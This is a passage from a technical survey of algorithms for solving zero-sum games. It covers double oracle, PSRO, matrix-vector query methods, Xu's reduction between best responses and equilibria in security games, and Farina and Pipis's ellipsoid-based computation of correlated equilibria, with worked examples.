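The players' current strategies also converge, which the averaging argument could not guarantee. Their distance from the set of equilibria shrinks by a constant factor in each round (linear convergence) until it reaches a floor that depends on the projection error. The factor depends on a constant of the game that is generally hard to compute, and the number of calls needed for each projection depends on the facial distance. A weaker guarantee, which does not involve the game's constant, is that at least one of the first T pairs of strategies has a gap of order 1/√T. In the paper's experiments on standard game-tree benchmarks, a simpler version without the prediction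 did better than earlier projection-free methods, although its proven rate is worse.

### Double oracle

Fictitious play and Frank–Wolfe methods take a small step towards each best response. The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, adds the response to a collection and lets a linear programme decide how much to use it:

1. Start with a few pure strategies for each player.
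2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which the players may use only these strategies.
3. Compute each player's best response, in the full game, to the opponent's strategy in that equilibrium.
4. If neither response does better than the equilibrium, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the collection and return to step 2.

In the game with three targets and one guard, suppose that the algorithm starts with covering target 3 and attacking target 3.

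| Defender may cover | Attacker may attack | Defender's loss in the small game | Response added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | attack 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2 | cover 2 |
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1.2 | none |

The third small game already has the right value and strategies, and the algorithm never considers target 1. If it starts with covering and attacking target 1, it needs five small games, and the collection ends up containing every strategy.

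The algorithm always stops, because each pass adds at least one new pure strategy and there are finitely many. In practice it usually stops before adding them all. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that tens or hundreds of passes are typically enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate. They also prove that the algorithm can take exponentially many passes.

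Some games require this for a trivial reason. If one player writes a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it, every exact equilibrium mixes over all 2ᵏ strings, so the collection must contain them all. But an ε-equilibrium takes only about 1/ε passes. Zhang and Sandholm therefore looked for games that have a simple equilibrium but where finding even an approximate one is slow.

In the main example, both players choose a number from 0 to n − 1, and the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to choose n − 1. Let M be the largest number in either collection. Against any mixture of numbers up to M, a number above M + 1 wins exactly 1 point, while M + 1 wins at least 1 point, and more if M has positive probability. The largest number in the collections can therefore rise by at most one per pass. If the players choose their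 numbers bit by bit, with k = 50 bits, the game can be described in about 50 steps, but n is about 10¹⁵. If both players start from random numbers, there is a one in four chance that both numbers are in the lower half, and the algorithm then needs more than 5 × 10¹⁴ passes.

A single call would have been enough if it had computed the best response to an opponent who tosses a coin for every bit, which is n − 1. Double oracle never makes this call because it computes best responses only to mixtures of strategies it has already collected.

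This example relies on players who cannot see each other's earlier bits. For zero-sum games in tree form with full observation, Zhang and Sandholm prove an exponential bound only when an adversary picks the starting strategies, the equilibria of the small games and the best responses. Two variants, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, add moves at individual decision points instead of complete strategies, and they finish in a number of passes polynomial in the size of the game tree.

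### Asking for every payoff

A best-response call returns one optimal reply, while a matrix–vector query at strategies x and y returns Ay and Aᵀx, which list the payoffs of every pure strategy. Hedge uses this information and needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to find an ε-equilibrium. In the early 2000s, Arkadi Nemirovski and Yurii Nesterov independently found methods that need about 1/ε. No one improved on this rate for two decades, and there were reasons to think it was the limit. For instance, if both players use no-regret rules and observe payoffs only for the strategies they actually play, their average regret cannot in general shrink faster than 1/T.

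*Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) gets below it with an algorithm that needs about ε^(−8/9) queries. The algorithm replaces the game with a sequence of easier games in which the players pay a penalty for moving far from their current strategies. A binary search sets the penalty so that each easier game has a solution close to the starting point. While solving these games, the algorithm builds an approximate model of the payoff matrix. Any query that brings the players no closer to the solution reveals an error in the model, and the number of such errors is limited. The limit for no-regret play does not apply because the algorithm can choose its queries freely.

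A year later, Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026), in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*, reduced the number to about ε^(−2/3) by carrying the model over from one easier game to the next. Guy Kornowski and Ohad Shamir had proved that no deterministic algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, the counts are 1,000,000 for Hedge, 1,000 for the methods of Nemirovski and Nesterov, 464 for the 2025 algorithm and 100 for the 2026 one.

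These counts do not translate directly into faster programs. Karmarkar and colleagues leave open whether their algorithms can also save running time or memory. Their results also apply to players who choose probability vectors or points in a ball, rather than points in a general polytope. In the ranking duel, one query would return a payoff for every possible ranking. In the bilinear form, the main computation is optimising over X, so the number of best-response calls is usually the better measure.

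### When the best responses are learned

In games such as StarCraft, nobody can compute a best response exactly. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, follows the structure of double oracle but uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play against the current mixture. It estimates the payoffs of the small game by playing the collected strategies against each other. Each response may take millions of simulated moves to train, so needing fewer responses can save a great deal of computation.

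PSRO can use various rules for choosing the mixture to train against, such as an equilibrium of the small game or equal weights. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that for any rule based only on the payoffs in the small game, any starting strategy and any N, there is a symmetric N × N game in which PSRO either fails to reach an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N strategies, even with exact best responses.

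A simple game shows why. Number the strategies from 1 to N, and let strategy i beat every lower-numbered strategy by 1 + 1/i. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose N. Suppose that the collection contains strategies 1 to d. Against any mixture of them, a strategy i outside the collection earns exactly 1 + 1/i, so the best of these is d + 1. If some strategy in the collection does better than d + 1, PSRO adds nothing, so the rule is applied to the same payoffs again and the process is stuck. Otherwise PSRO adds d + 1, so it can reach the equilibrium only by adding every strategy up to N.

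In this game, no mixture of collected strategies leads to N any faster. Zhang and colleagues also construct games where the rule causes the slowness. For any rule and any odd number S, they give a game whose equilibrium mixes S strategies and on which the rule has to add every strategy, while a rule that knows the full game needs at most S + 2 additions.

Their own method, Global PSRO, is meant to get some of this benefit without knowing the full game. It trains responses to several mixtures, one from a standard rule and the others random. For each response, it estimates how much the best opponent would win against the least exploitable mixture of the collection with that response added. It keeps the response with the lowest estimate and also adds the opponent it trained to make that estimate. With exact responses and many random mixtures, the expected number of additions on the games built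 to defeat a given rule is at most about 2 + 2S.

In the experiments, the method generally did better in the larger games. In Goofspiel with 13 cards, where players bid cards for prizes, its estimated exploitability after 153.6 million simulated steps was 0.046. Standard PSRO, which trains against the small game's equilibrium, reached 0.193, and the best of the other methods reached 0.132. After 19.2 million steps, one rival was ahead, with 0.244 against the method's 0.305. In the tiny game of Kuhn poker, standard PSRO did as well or slightly better. Much of the method's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced its selection step with a random choice among the trained responses.

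Exploitability in the 13-card game is estimated using trained opponents, because finding the exact value takes too much computation. If training misses the strongest reply, the estimate for a collection is too low. Liar's Dice and Leduc poker are small enough to evaluate exactly, and Global PSRO had the lowest exploitability there too.

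## Using an equilibrium algorithm to compute best responses

The exact methods so far all depend on best responses, either through an oracle or through short descriptions that make best responses easy to compute. If best responses over some polytope are intractable, these methods fail, but another might still find equilibria. Immorlica and colleagues did not consider this possibility, but Xu examined it for security games.

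Suppose an algorithm solves every game in which player 1's polytope is X and the payoffs belong to some class. Given any linear function, a reverse reduction calls this algorithm polynomially many times and returns a point of X that maximises the function. If such a reduction exists, solving these games is at least as hard as computing best responses over X.

### Unrestricted payoffs

If the class of games contains every payoff matrix, one call to the equilibrium algorithm is enough to compute a best response. To maximise c·x, we can use a game in which the opponent has a single action and player 1 receives c·x. Her minimax strategy is then a best response, and so is every pure strategy it plays with positive probability.

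The trick also works when the opponent's polytope is fixed. In the ranking duel, the entries of the opponent's table always sum to n, so if every column of M equals c/n, player 1's payoff is exactly c·x whatever the opponent plays. For other polytopes, we can get the same payoff by using the extra coordinate fixed at 1.

An algorithm that computes equilibria for arbitrary payoff matrices can also compute best responses, because it can be run on games where the opponent's strategy doesn't affect the payoff. Whether an equilibrium algorithm can compute best responses is therefore a nontrivial question only when the payoff matrices are restricted.

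### Security games

In a security game, a defender protects n targets and an attacker strikes one of them. The defender's pure strategies are the sets of targets she can cover at the same time, and E is the collection of these sets. If the attacker strikes target i, the defender receives rᵢ if she covers it and cᵢ if she does not, where rᵢ > cᵢ. In the zero-sum version, the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. The game with three targets and one guard is an example, with every rᵢ = 0 and c = (−1, −2, −3).

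Write each set in E as a vector with a 1 for each target in the set and a 0 for each of the others. The polytope P of all averages of these vectors contains the defender's mixed strategies, and xᵢ is the probability that she covers target i. A strike on i pays her

cᵢ + (rᵢ − cᵢ)xᵢ

on average. The payoff matrix is diagonal, apart from the term that the defender cannot influence, so its columns cannot all be equal and the trick for unrestricted payoffs fails. A minimax strategy maximises the smallest of n numbers, each of which depends on a single coordinate. A best response maximises a weighted sum of all the coordinates.

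Against an attacker who strikes with probabilities y, covering target i is worth wᵢ = yᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ), and the defender wants the set in E with the greatest total weight. The weights are never negative. Conversely, any nonnegative weights that are not all 0 come from some attacker, who strikes target i with probability proportional to wᵢ/(rᵢ − cᵢ). Xu gives examples from airports, ports and flights, in which the best-response problem is a standard problem of combinatorial optimisation:

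| Defender's resources | Best-response problem |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints that can go anywhere | choose the k largest weights |
| Police units, each limited to certain targets | maximum-weight bipartite matching |
| Air marshals, each covering several flights | maximum-weight coverage |
| Patrol boats moving between positions over time | k paths that collect the most weight |
| Screening machines with limited capacity, several of them needed for each passenger | packing, which includes the independent set problem |

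Xu proves that, for every collection E, the minimax equilibria of zero-sum security games over E can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the defender's best responses can. The equilibrium algorithm has to handle all payoffs r and c for the given E, because a single game with convenient payoffs can be easy to solve even when best responses are hard to compute.

The proof that a best-response algorithm can be used to compute equilibria is the ellipsoid argument, simplified because the attacker has only n pure strategies. The proof of the converse uses the equilibrium solver to test whether a point lies in a polytope, and then uses that test to optimise.

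### A game that tests a point

No game solver can test membership in P, so the obvious way to compute best responses with one fails. Suppose there are two targets, and one defender must always cover both while another may cover both or neither. Only the second defender's polytope contains the point (½, ½). But in every security game, both defenders have the same unique minimax strategy, which is to cover both targets, so solving games cannot distinguish the two polytopes.

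Xu therefore enlarges the polytope by adding to E every subset of every set in E. He calls the added sets sub-strategies. Let P̂ be the polytope of averages over the enlarged collection. Since the weights in a best-response problem are nonnegative, leaving out targets never increases the total weight, so the maximum over P̂ equals the maximum over P.

A point z with nonnegative coordinates belongs to P̂ exactly when some point x of P dominates it, meaning that xᵢ ≥ zᵢ for every target i. If z is a mixture of sub-strategies, replacing each sub-strategy with a full set that contains it gives such an x. Conversely, if x dominates z, the defender can draw a set from the mixture for x and then drop each target i in that set independently with probability 1 − zᵢ/xᵢ. She then covers each target i with probability zᵢ.

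If all the coordinates of z are positive, we can test whether some point of P dominates z by solving one game. Set cᵢ = 0 and rᵢ = 1/zᵢ, so that the defender's expected payoff is xᵢ/zᵢ when target i is attacked. She can guarantee at least 1 exactly when some x in P has xᵢ ≥ zᵢ for every i, so the value of the game is at least 1 if and only if z belongs to P̂.

In the example with one guard and three targets, suppose z = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), whose coordinates sum to 0.9. The defender's best coverage is z/0.9, which makes all three ratios equal to 1/0.9, about 1.11, so the point passes. For z = (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), the sum is 1.1 and the value is 1/1.1, about 0.91, so the point fails. The first point is not in P, where the coordinates must sum to 1, but it is in P̂.

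Xu's own construction also handles coordinates equal to 0, where the ratio is undefined. For such a target he sets cᵢ = 1 and rᵢ = 2. The payoff from a strike there is always at least 1, so it cannot bring the value below 1, and the target correctly has no effect on the test. For positive coordinates he uses the same ratios as payoffs. A point with a negative coordinate fails the test immediately, so no game needs to be solved.

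The solution contains more than a yes or no. When all the coordinates of z are positive, the value is the largest factor by which one can scale z and stay in P̂. And when z fails, the attacker's minimax strategy y gives a separating inequality. Let v < 1 be the value. Since y holds the defender to v, every x in P satisfies

Σ (yᵢ/zᵢ)xᵢ ≤ v,

where the sum leaves out targets with zᵢ = 0, which the attacker never strikes because they pay her at least 1. At x = z the left-hand side is Σ yᵢ = 1, so z violates the inequality. For z = (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), the attacker's strategy is z/1.1, and the inequality reduces to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, which is the constraint that z breaks.

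### From the test to a best response

Xu uses only the value of each game, which gives a membership oracle for P̂. He then applies the equivalence of membership and optimisation, with the origin as the known point of the polytope. But the equivalence requires a point in the interior, and the origin is a corner of P̂.

An interior point of P̂ is easy to find. For each target i, we test the point with 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, which passes exactly when some set in E contains i. After we remove the targets that fail, P̂ contains the origin and all of these points, so the point whose coordinates all equal 1/(2n) is at least 1/(2n) away from the boundary. The relaxation also handles the earlier example of a hidden corner w at the end of a line segment. Once the collection includes sub-strategies, we can find w one coordinate at a time with n tests.

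If the solver also returns the attacker's strategy, the separating inequalities make this step unnecessary, and the ellipsoid method can optimise over P̂ directly.

The optimum over P̂ may still be a sub-strategy that the defender cannot use. For example, an air marshal's schedule must be a round trip, but if the return flight has weight 0, the outgoing flight alone has the same total weight. Xu therefore adds a small bonus ε to every weight. Any sub-strategy outside E then has a strictly smaller total than a feasible set that contains it, so the optimal vertex belongs to E. The bonus must be too small to make a suboptimal set optimal. If the weights take q bits to write, two different totals differ by at least 2^(−q), and setting ε = 2^(−q)/(2n) keeps the sum of the bonuses to at most 2^(−q)/2.

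As a small example of the reduction, suppose a patrol can cover either sites 1 and 2 together or site 3 alone, and the weights are (4, 0, 3). Different totals differ by at least 1, so adding 1/6 to each weight cannot reverse their order, and the weights become 4⅙, ⅙ and 3⅙. The program starts with only the constraints that each site's coverage lies between 0 and 1, so its first point is (1, 1, 1).

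- The game for (1, 1, 1) pays the defender xᵢ for a strike on site i. Its value is ½, since she can do no better than toss a coin between her two options. One minimax strategy for the attacker is to strike sites 1 and 3 with probability ½ each, which gives the inequality x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1.
- The best point that satisfies this inequality is (1, 1, 0), with weight 4⅓. The game for it has value 1, so it passes.

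The answer is to cover sites 1 and 2. Without the bonus, the program could have stopped at (1, 0, 0), which also passes and has weight 4, though the patrol cannot cover site 1 alone. This run maximises over the inequalities found so far, which can take many rounds on larger problems. The ellipsoid method takes at most polynomially many rounds.

### Which security games are easy

*Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) classifies the computational complexity of games in which each of the defender's units covers a group of targets from a list of allowed groups. Its NP-hardness results hold even for zero-sum games.

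| | Single targets | Groups of up to two | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Units with different options | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Xu's theorem recovers the row for identical units from known results about covering. Choosing k pairs that cover the most weight reduces to a matching problem, which Edmonds's methods solve in polynomial time, while the same problem for triples is NP-hard. The original proof for triples, by Korzhyk and colleagues, amounts to a single domination test. Their game has n targets, n/3 units and a list of triples, and the defender's payoff is 1 if the attacked target is covered and 0 otherwise. This is the game for the point (1, 1, …, 1). Its value is 1 exactly when n/3 of the triples cover every target, and deciding whether such triples exist is NP-complete.

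The problem is tractable when each marshal covers a pair of flights, but not through the most natural linear programme. Suppose there are three marshals and six flights, and the flights form two triangles in which each side is a pair that one marshal can cover. If every pair has probability ½, the probabilities add up to three, the number of marshals, and each flight is in two pairs, so every flight appears to be fully covered. But three pairs can cover at most five of the six flights, so the domination test for (1, …, 1) has value 5/6 instead of 1. Korzhyk and colleagues avoid this error by working with whole allocations and using a matching algorithm to find violated constraints.

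The theorem also extends known hardness results. If a guard at a junction protects that junction and its neighbours, computing a best response is the optimisation version of the dominating set problem, so computing a minimax strategy is NP-hard. Earlier work had shown NP-hardness only for games in which the defender moves first. Letchford and Conitzer (2013), in *Solving Security Games on Graphs via Marginal Probabilities*, found both polynomial and NP-hard cases among patrols of the vertices of a graph. Xu points out that a greedy algorithm or a dynamic programme computes the best response in two of their polynomial cases.

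### Patrols in space and time

The question that the reverse reduction answers arose in work on moving patrols. *Solving Zero-Sum Security Games in Discretized Spatio-Temporal Domains* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2014) models boats that protect ferries. The boats move along a line at limited speed, and each protects every ferry within a fixed distance. The attacker chooses a ferry and a moment, and gains the ferry's weight at that moment if no boat is within that distance. The defender's best response is a set of K patrol paths that protects the most weight.

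If the boats' protected ranges never overlap, this is nearly a flow problem. The only difference is that a flow would count a position's weight twice if two boats were there, but this doesn't matter because some optimal plan keeps the boats' paths apart. For the general case, Xu and his co-authors had only a greedy algorithm that collects at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum weight.

They also proved that computing best responses is NP-hard under a mild limit on acceleration. A boat with maximum speed Δ can change its velocity by up to 2Δ between one step and the next, by reversing at full speed, and the problem is already NP-hard when that change is limited to 2(Δ − 1). Separation for the game's linear programme is therefore NP-hard too. But Xu and colleagues noted that the game itself might still be easy to solve. Solving it requires optimising only one linear function, the guaranteed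 payoff, over the programme's feasible region, while separation is equivalent to being able to maximise every linear function over that region.

Xu's theorem closes this gap, although the patrol games are slightly narrower than the games in his proof, because the defender of a ferry can avoid losses but never receives a reward. The domination test still works if she loses 1/(1 − zᵢ) when target i is attacked uncovered and nothing when it is covered. Her expected loss from a strike on i is then (1 − xᵢ)/(1 − zᵢ), which is at most 1 exactly when xᵢ ≥ zᵢ. If zᵢ = 1, the loss would have to be infinite, but scaling z down slightly before the test avoids this without changing the answer.

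The reverse reduction can also give algorithms for best responses. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* (Behnezhad, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2017) exactly solves the game without an acceleration limit, for any number of boats. Its algorithm groups positions that are equivalent for every future move, which leaves on the order of T³A intervals for A targets and T moments, however finely the line is divided. It then describes the boats' positions at each moment as a flow, and links the flows so that no boat has to exceed its speed limit. Since this algorithm handles all weights, the reverse reduction turns it into a polynomial-time algorithm for exact best responses, for which the 2014 paper had only the greedy approximation.

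### When the attacker has his own goals

The attacker's gains need not equal the defender's losses. Suppose the attacker receives ρᵢ from striking target i if it is uncovered and a smaller amount ζᵢ if the defender covers it. Security agencies often assume that the attacker watches the patrols before he strikes. In that case the defender commits to her probabilities first, and the attacker then plays a best response, breaking ties in her favour. Her best commitment and his reply form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

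To find a Stackelberg equilibrium, a program solves a linear programme for each target k, maximising the defender's payoff from a strike on k subject to the attacker finding k at least as good as any other target. Xu states that this problem, too, can be solved in polynomial time if and only if best responses can be computed in polynomial time. An algorithm for Stackelberg equilibria can be used to compute best responses because it also solves zero-sum games, a special case in which the defender does no worse by moving first.

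The other half of the equivalence needs an extra assumption. The defender may have to avoid covering k to draw the attacker to it, so the separation problem can give k a negative weight, but Xu's best-response problem allows only nonnegative weights. If the defender may always leave a target uncovered, as Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr assume, she can set the weight of k to 0, solve the best-response problem, and remove k from the solution. Without this assumption, the equivalence can fail.

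For example, suppose that the defender can either cover all the targets, or leave target 0 open and use n/3 triples to cover as many as possible of the other n. A strike on target 0 gives her 2 if it is uncovered and 3 if it is covered, and a strike on any other target gives her 0 if it is uncovered and 1 if it is covered. Covering everything is therefore a best response to any attacker. The attacker gains 1 from target 0 if it is uncovered and 0 if it is covered, and he gains n from any other target if it is uncovered and ½ if it is covered. If she covers everything, he strikes one of the other targets and she receives 1. To receive 2 or more, she must make target 0 his best choice, and she can do so only if some n/3 triples cover all the others. Finding her best commitment is therefore NP-hard, although finding a best response is trivial.

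When the attacker cannot observe the patrols, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. Computing one is believed to be intractable for general two-player games, but not for security games. Xu uses a result of Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) that converts the game into a zero-sum one. The conversion keeps the attacker's payoffs and replaces the defender's with their negatives. It also multiplies each attack probability yᵢ by (rᵢ − cᵢ)/(ρᵢ − ζᵢ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This keeps the defender's weights in the same proportions, so her best responses do not change. The attacker's new strategy is still a best response because he was already indifferent among the targets he strikes.

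In the three-target game, suppose that losing target 2 reduces the defender's payoff by 4 instead of 2, while the attacker still gains 2 from it. The defender's equilibrium coverage stays at (0, 0.4, 0.6). The attacker's equilibrium strategy changes from (0, 0.6, 0.4) to (0, 3/7, 4/7), so that covering either target 2 or target 3 is worth 12/7 to the defender.

A security game can have several Nash equilibria that give the defender different payoffs. Finding the best equilibrium for one player is NP-hard in general two-player games, but Xu proves that in security games it requires computing only polynomially many best responses. The attacker's equilibrium strategies form a polytope, and the defender's equilibrium payoff is linear in the attacker's strategy over that polytope.

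### Several targets at once, and several kinds of attacker

*Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) lets the attacker strike up to a fixed number of targets, whose joint value may differ from the sum of their separate values. In their example of a 20-node network, losing either of two nodes reduces a measure of connectivity by 39, but losing both reduces it by 238. The payoff is therefore not linear in the targets' coverage probabilities. Wang and Shroff make it linear again by using two coordinates for each set of targets that the attacker could strike, namely the probability that the defender covers the whole set and the probability that she covers none of it. With 100 targets and up to two strikes, there are at most 10,100 coordinates.

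They state that an equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time if and only if optimising over these coordinates takes polynomial time. Best responses do give equilibria, but the converse is too broad because the statement allows weights of any sign. If the payoffs in the example with target 0 and the triples are additive and zero-sum, covering every target is minimax in every game. Yet with weight −n on target 0 and 1 on each of the others, finding the best set solves the covering problem for triples. The proof also relies on separation for the game's linear programme, a step that Xu and his co-authors had warned does not settle how hard the game is.

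With additive payoffs and nonnegative weights, the domination test also works when the attacker strikes several targets. Let the defender's expected payoff be the sum of xᵢ/zᵢ − 1 over the targets struck. If the attacker may also strike nothing, he can always hold her payoff to at most 0, and he can push it below 0 exactly when every x in P falls short of z in some coordinate. The value is therefore 0 if z belongs to P̂ and negative otherwise.

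The equivalence does not hold when the defender is unsure which type of attacker she faces. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, considers a defender who can cover any r targets and an attacker whose type, drawn at random, determines what each target is worth to him. The defender can easily compute a best response by picking the r targets with the largest weights. Even so, Conitzer reports that finding the best commitment is NP-hard. Whether a Nash equilibrium can be found in polynomial time is unknown. He and his co-authors have an algorithm that seems fast, but they can neither prove nor refute that it always runs in polynomial time. The conversion to a zero-sum game fails because each type's attack probabilities have their own fixed total. Each type would therefore need its own rescaling, and the defender's weights would no longer stay in proportion.

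## Where finding an equilibrium is easier than finding a best response

Xu's theorem assumes an algorithm that solves security games with any payoffs. But an algorithm for one fixed game only has to find two strategies that are best responses to each other. It doesn't have to find a best response to any other strategy.

### The maximum-cut game

In a simple example, player 1 chooses a sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, for each of n nodes. Player 2 chooses a weight wᵢⱼ between −1 and 1 for each pair of nodes, and player 1 receives the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs. This payoff is linear in the products sᵢsⱼ, so these n(n−1)/2 products serve as player 1's coordinates. Player 2's polytope is a cube.

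If player 1 tosses a fair coin for each sign, every product averages 0, so her expected payoff is 0 against any weights. If player 2 sets every weight to 0, the payoff is 0 for any signs. The value is therefore 0, and both strategies are minimax.

Best responses to other weights can be much harder to find. Take a network on the n nodes, and let wᵢⱼ be −1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Player 1's signs divide the nodes into two groups, and her payoff is the number of links between the groups minus the number inside them. The total number of links is fixed, so she maximises her payoff by maximising the number between the groups. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. In a ring of five nodes, the best division puts four links between the groups and one inside, so her payoff is 3.

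Changing the payoffs can make the equilibrium hard to compute too. Suppose player 2's weights, which now lie between −δ and δ, are added to the network's weights. If δ is at least 1, player 2 can cancel the network's weights, and random signs are still minimax. If δ is below 2/(n(n−1)), player 2 can change the payoff by less than 1, so rounding the value of the game up to a whole number gives player 1's best payoff from the network alone, and with it the size of the maximum cut. For 50 nodes, this threshold is 1/1,225.

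### Guards at junctions

Xu gives a similar example among security games. A road joins every pair of n junctions, and the attacker strikes one road. The defender posts k guards at junctions, and each guard protects every road that ends at its junction. The defender receives 1 if the struck road is protected and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a defender posts five guards among 20 junctions, with a road between every two, and each guard protects the roads that meet at their junction. Any placement protects 85 of the 190 roads, so posting the guards at random protects each road with probability 85/190, or about 0.447. No placement does better against an attacker who strikes a random road, so random posting is minimax. If the attacker instead strikes a random road from a smaller network G, a defender with k guards can be certain of protecting it exactly when some k junctions touch every road of G. Deciding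 whether such junctions exist is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, so computing a best response is NP-hard too.

Xu points out that this does not contradict his theorem, because the payoffs here are fixed. If the defender receives an extra 1 whenever the attacker strikes a road outside G, the value of the game is 1 exactly when some k junctions touch every road of G, so solving this modified game is NP-hard as well.

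Equilibria are easy to find in both examples because the games are symmetric. Relabelling the junctions leaves the guard game unchanged, so it turns any minimax strategy into a minimax strategy. The average of all these strategies is also minimax, and it protects every road with the same probability. In the maximum-cut game, the corresponding symmetry flips the sign of one node and the signs of the weights on all its pairs.

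### Good-enough responses

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) gives a separation that does not depend on symmetry, assuming that the value v of the game is known. A good-enough response to y is any strategy x with xᵀMy ≥ v. In the three-target game, the defender's value is −1.2. Against attack probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the defender's expected payoff is −1.1 for covering target 2 or 3 and −1.2 for covering target 1, so all three are good-enough responses, but covering target 1 is not a best response.

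A player who knows a minimax strategy can use it as a good-enough response to every opponent. Conversely, Farina and Pipis prove that a player can compute a minimax strategy using an oracle for good-enough responses and a separation oracle for the opponent's polytope. In a fixed game with a known value, the two tasks are therefore equally hard up to polynomial factors.

Their algorithm generalises one that Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden published in 2008 under the name "ellipsoid against hope". After subtracting v from every payoff, so that the value is 0, the program looks for a strategy of player 2 that holds player 1 below 0. No such strategy exists, but the failed search produces player 1's minimax strategy:

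1. Run the ellipsoid method over player 2's strategies.
2. If the centre y of the current ellipsoid is not a valid strategy, cut it off with an inequality from the separation oracle.
3. If it is valid, ask for a good-enough response x. Since xᵀMy ≥ 0, the requirement that xᵀMy be negative cuts off the centre.
4. When the ellipsoid is small enough to prove that the search has failed, collect the replies x₁, …, x_L.
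5. Solve the small game in which player 1 may mix only these replies.

The proof of failure uses only the collected replies, so player 2 could not hold player 1 below 0 even if she had no other strategies. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of them guarantees 0. (The ellipsoid method does not handle strict inequalities directly, so Farina and Pipis let player 2 multiply his strategy by any positive number and require a payoff of at most −1.)

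Two replies are enough in the three-target game. If the first centre is the strategy of attacking each target with probability 1/3, only covering target 3 is good enough. If the next centre is the strategy of always attacking target 2, only covering target 2 is good enough. For neither reply to be good enough, the attacker's probabilities would have to satisfy y₁ + 2y₂ > 1.2 and y₁ + 3y₃ > 1.2. Multiplying these inequalities by 0.6 and 0.4 and adding them gives y₁ + 1.2y₂ + 1.2y₃ > 1.2, which is impossible for probabilities that sum to 1. The two multipliers are the minimax probabilities of covering targets 3 and 2.

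### Correlated equilibria

Farina and Pipis use the algorithm to compute correlated equilibria, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution and tells each player only their own strategy. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by applying a rule that replaces each recommendation with another strategy. Allowing more rules makes the equilibrium stronger. Farina and Pipis allow rules that are linear maps from a player's polytope to itself.

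In 1989 Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler turned the search for such a distribution into a zero-sum game. A Correlator picks the distribution, and a Deviator picks a rule for each player. The Correlator receives the total amount that the players lose by following their rules. The Deviator can hold this to 0 with rules that change nothing, and the value of the game is 0. A distribution that guarantees 0 is an equilibrium, because otherwise the Deviator could profit by picking a rule that benefits one player and rules that change nothing for the others.

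The number of combinations can be doubly exponential in the size of the game, but the payoff is linear in a modest number N of averages over the distribution, so this is a bilinear game in N coordinates. A good-enough response is easy to compute because each player's rule is a linear map from a polytope to itself, and a linear programme can find a fixed point of such a map. If every player independently plays a fixed point of their own rule, the rules change nothing and the Correlator receives exactly 0.

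Finding a best response for the Correlator is NP-hard. The proof uses a two-player game that encodes a logical formula, where the players' payoffs add up to 2 only if their strategies describe an assignment that makes the formula true. Each player may also decline to play at the start, which gives both of them 0. Suppose the Deviator's rules make each player always decline. A player who follows the rule gets 0, so the Correlator's best response maximises the players' total payoff and finds a satisfying assignment if there is one. The Correlator can give a good-enough response by having both players decline.

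The result was the first polynomial-time algorithm for exact equilibria of this kind in extensive-form games. The bound on its number of oracle calls grows as N⁷. For two players with 100 coordinates each, N is 20,000 and the bound exceeds 10³⁰, so Farina and Pipis ask for a more practical method.

### Weaker oracles

Farina and Pipis also asked whether their method extends from polytopes to general convex sets. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024) extends it with a combined oracle, which takes any point y and returns either a good-enough response or an inequality that separates y from player 2's set. The oracle does not need to determine whether y is a valid strategy, because either output gives the ellipsoid method a valid cut. In the correlated-equilibrium game, y describes a set of linear maps. If one of these maps has no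 fixed point in its player's strategy set, it must send some point in that set outside it, so the map violates an inequality that every valid map satisfies.

*Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) lets the response be a lottery over polynomially many strategies and allows small errors in both kinds of answer. In *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025), the payoff need not be linear in player 1's choice, because the solution is a distribution over her choices. *Polynomial-time computation of ℓₚ-contraction fixed points for even p* (2026) applies the idea to maps that bring points closer together, and notes that such an oracle can exist even when both separation and best responses are hard.

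### Hard problems with easy duels, and the reverse

Immorlica and colleagues instead compare solving an optimisation problem alone with solving its duel. In one of their examples, the single-player problem is hard and the duel is easy. The player answers a hard yes-or-no question, and then a fair coin comes up "yes" or "no". An answer that doesn't match the coin costs 2. An answer that matches costs 0 if it is correct and 1 if it is wrong. A single player minimises the expected cost by answering correctly, so the single-player problem is as hard as the question.

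In the duel, players who give the same answer tie. If their answers differ, the one whose answer matches the chance outcome wins, whether or not that answer is correct. Every strategy earns ½ against every other, so every strategy is both minimax and a best response. This duel is therefore not an example where finding an equilibrium is easier than finding a best response.

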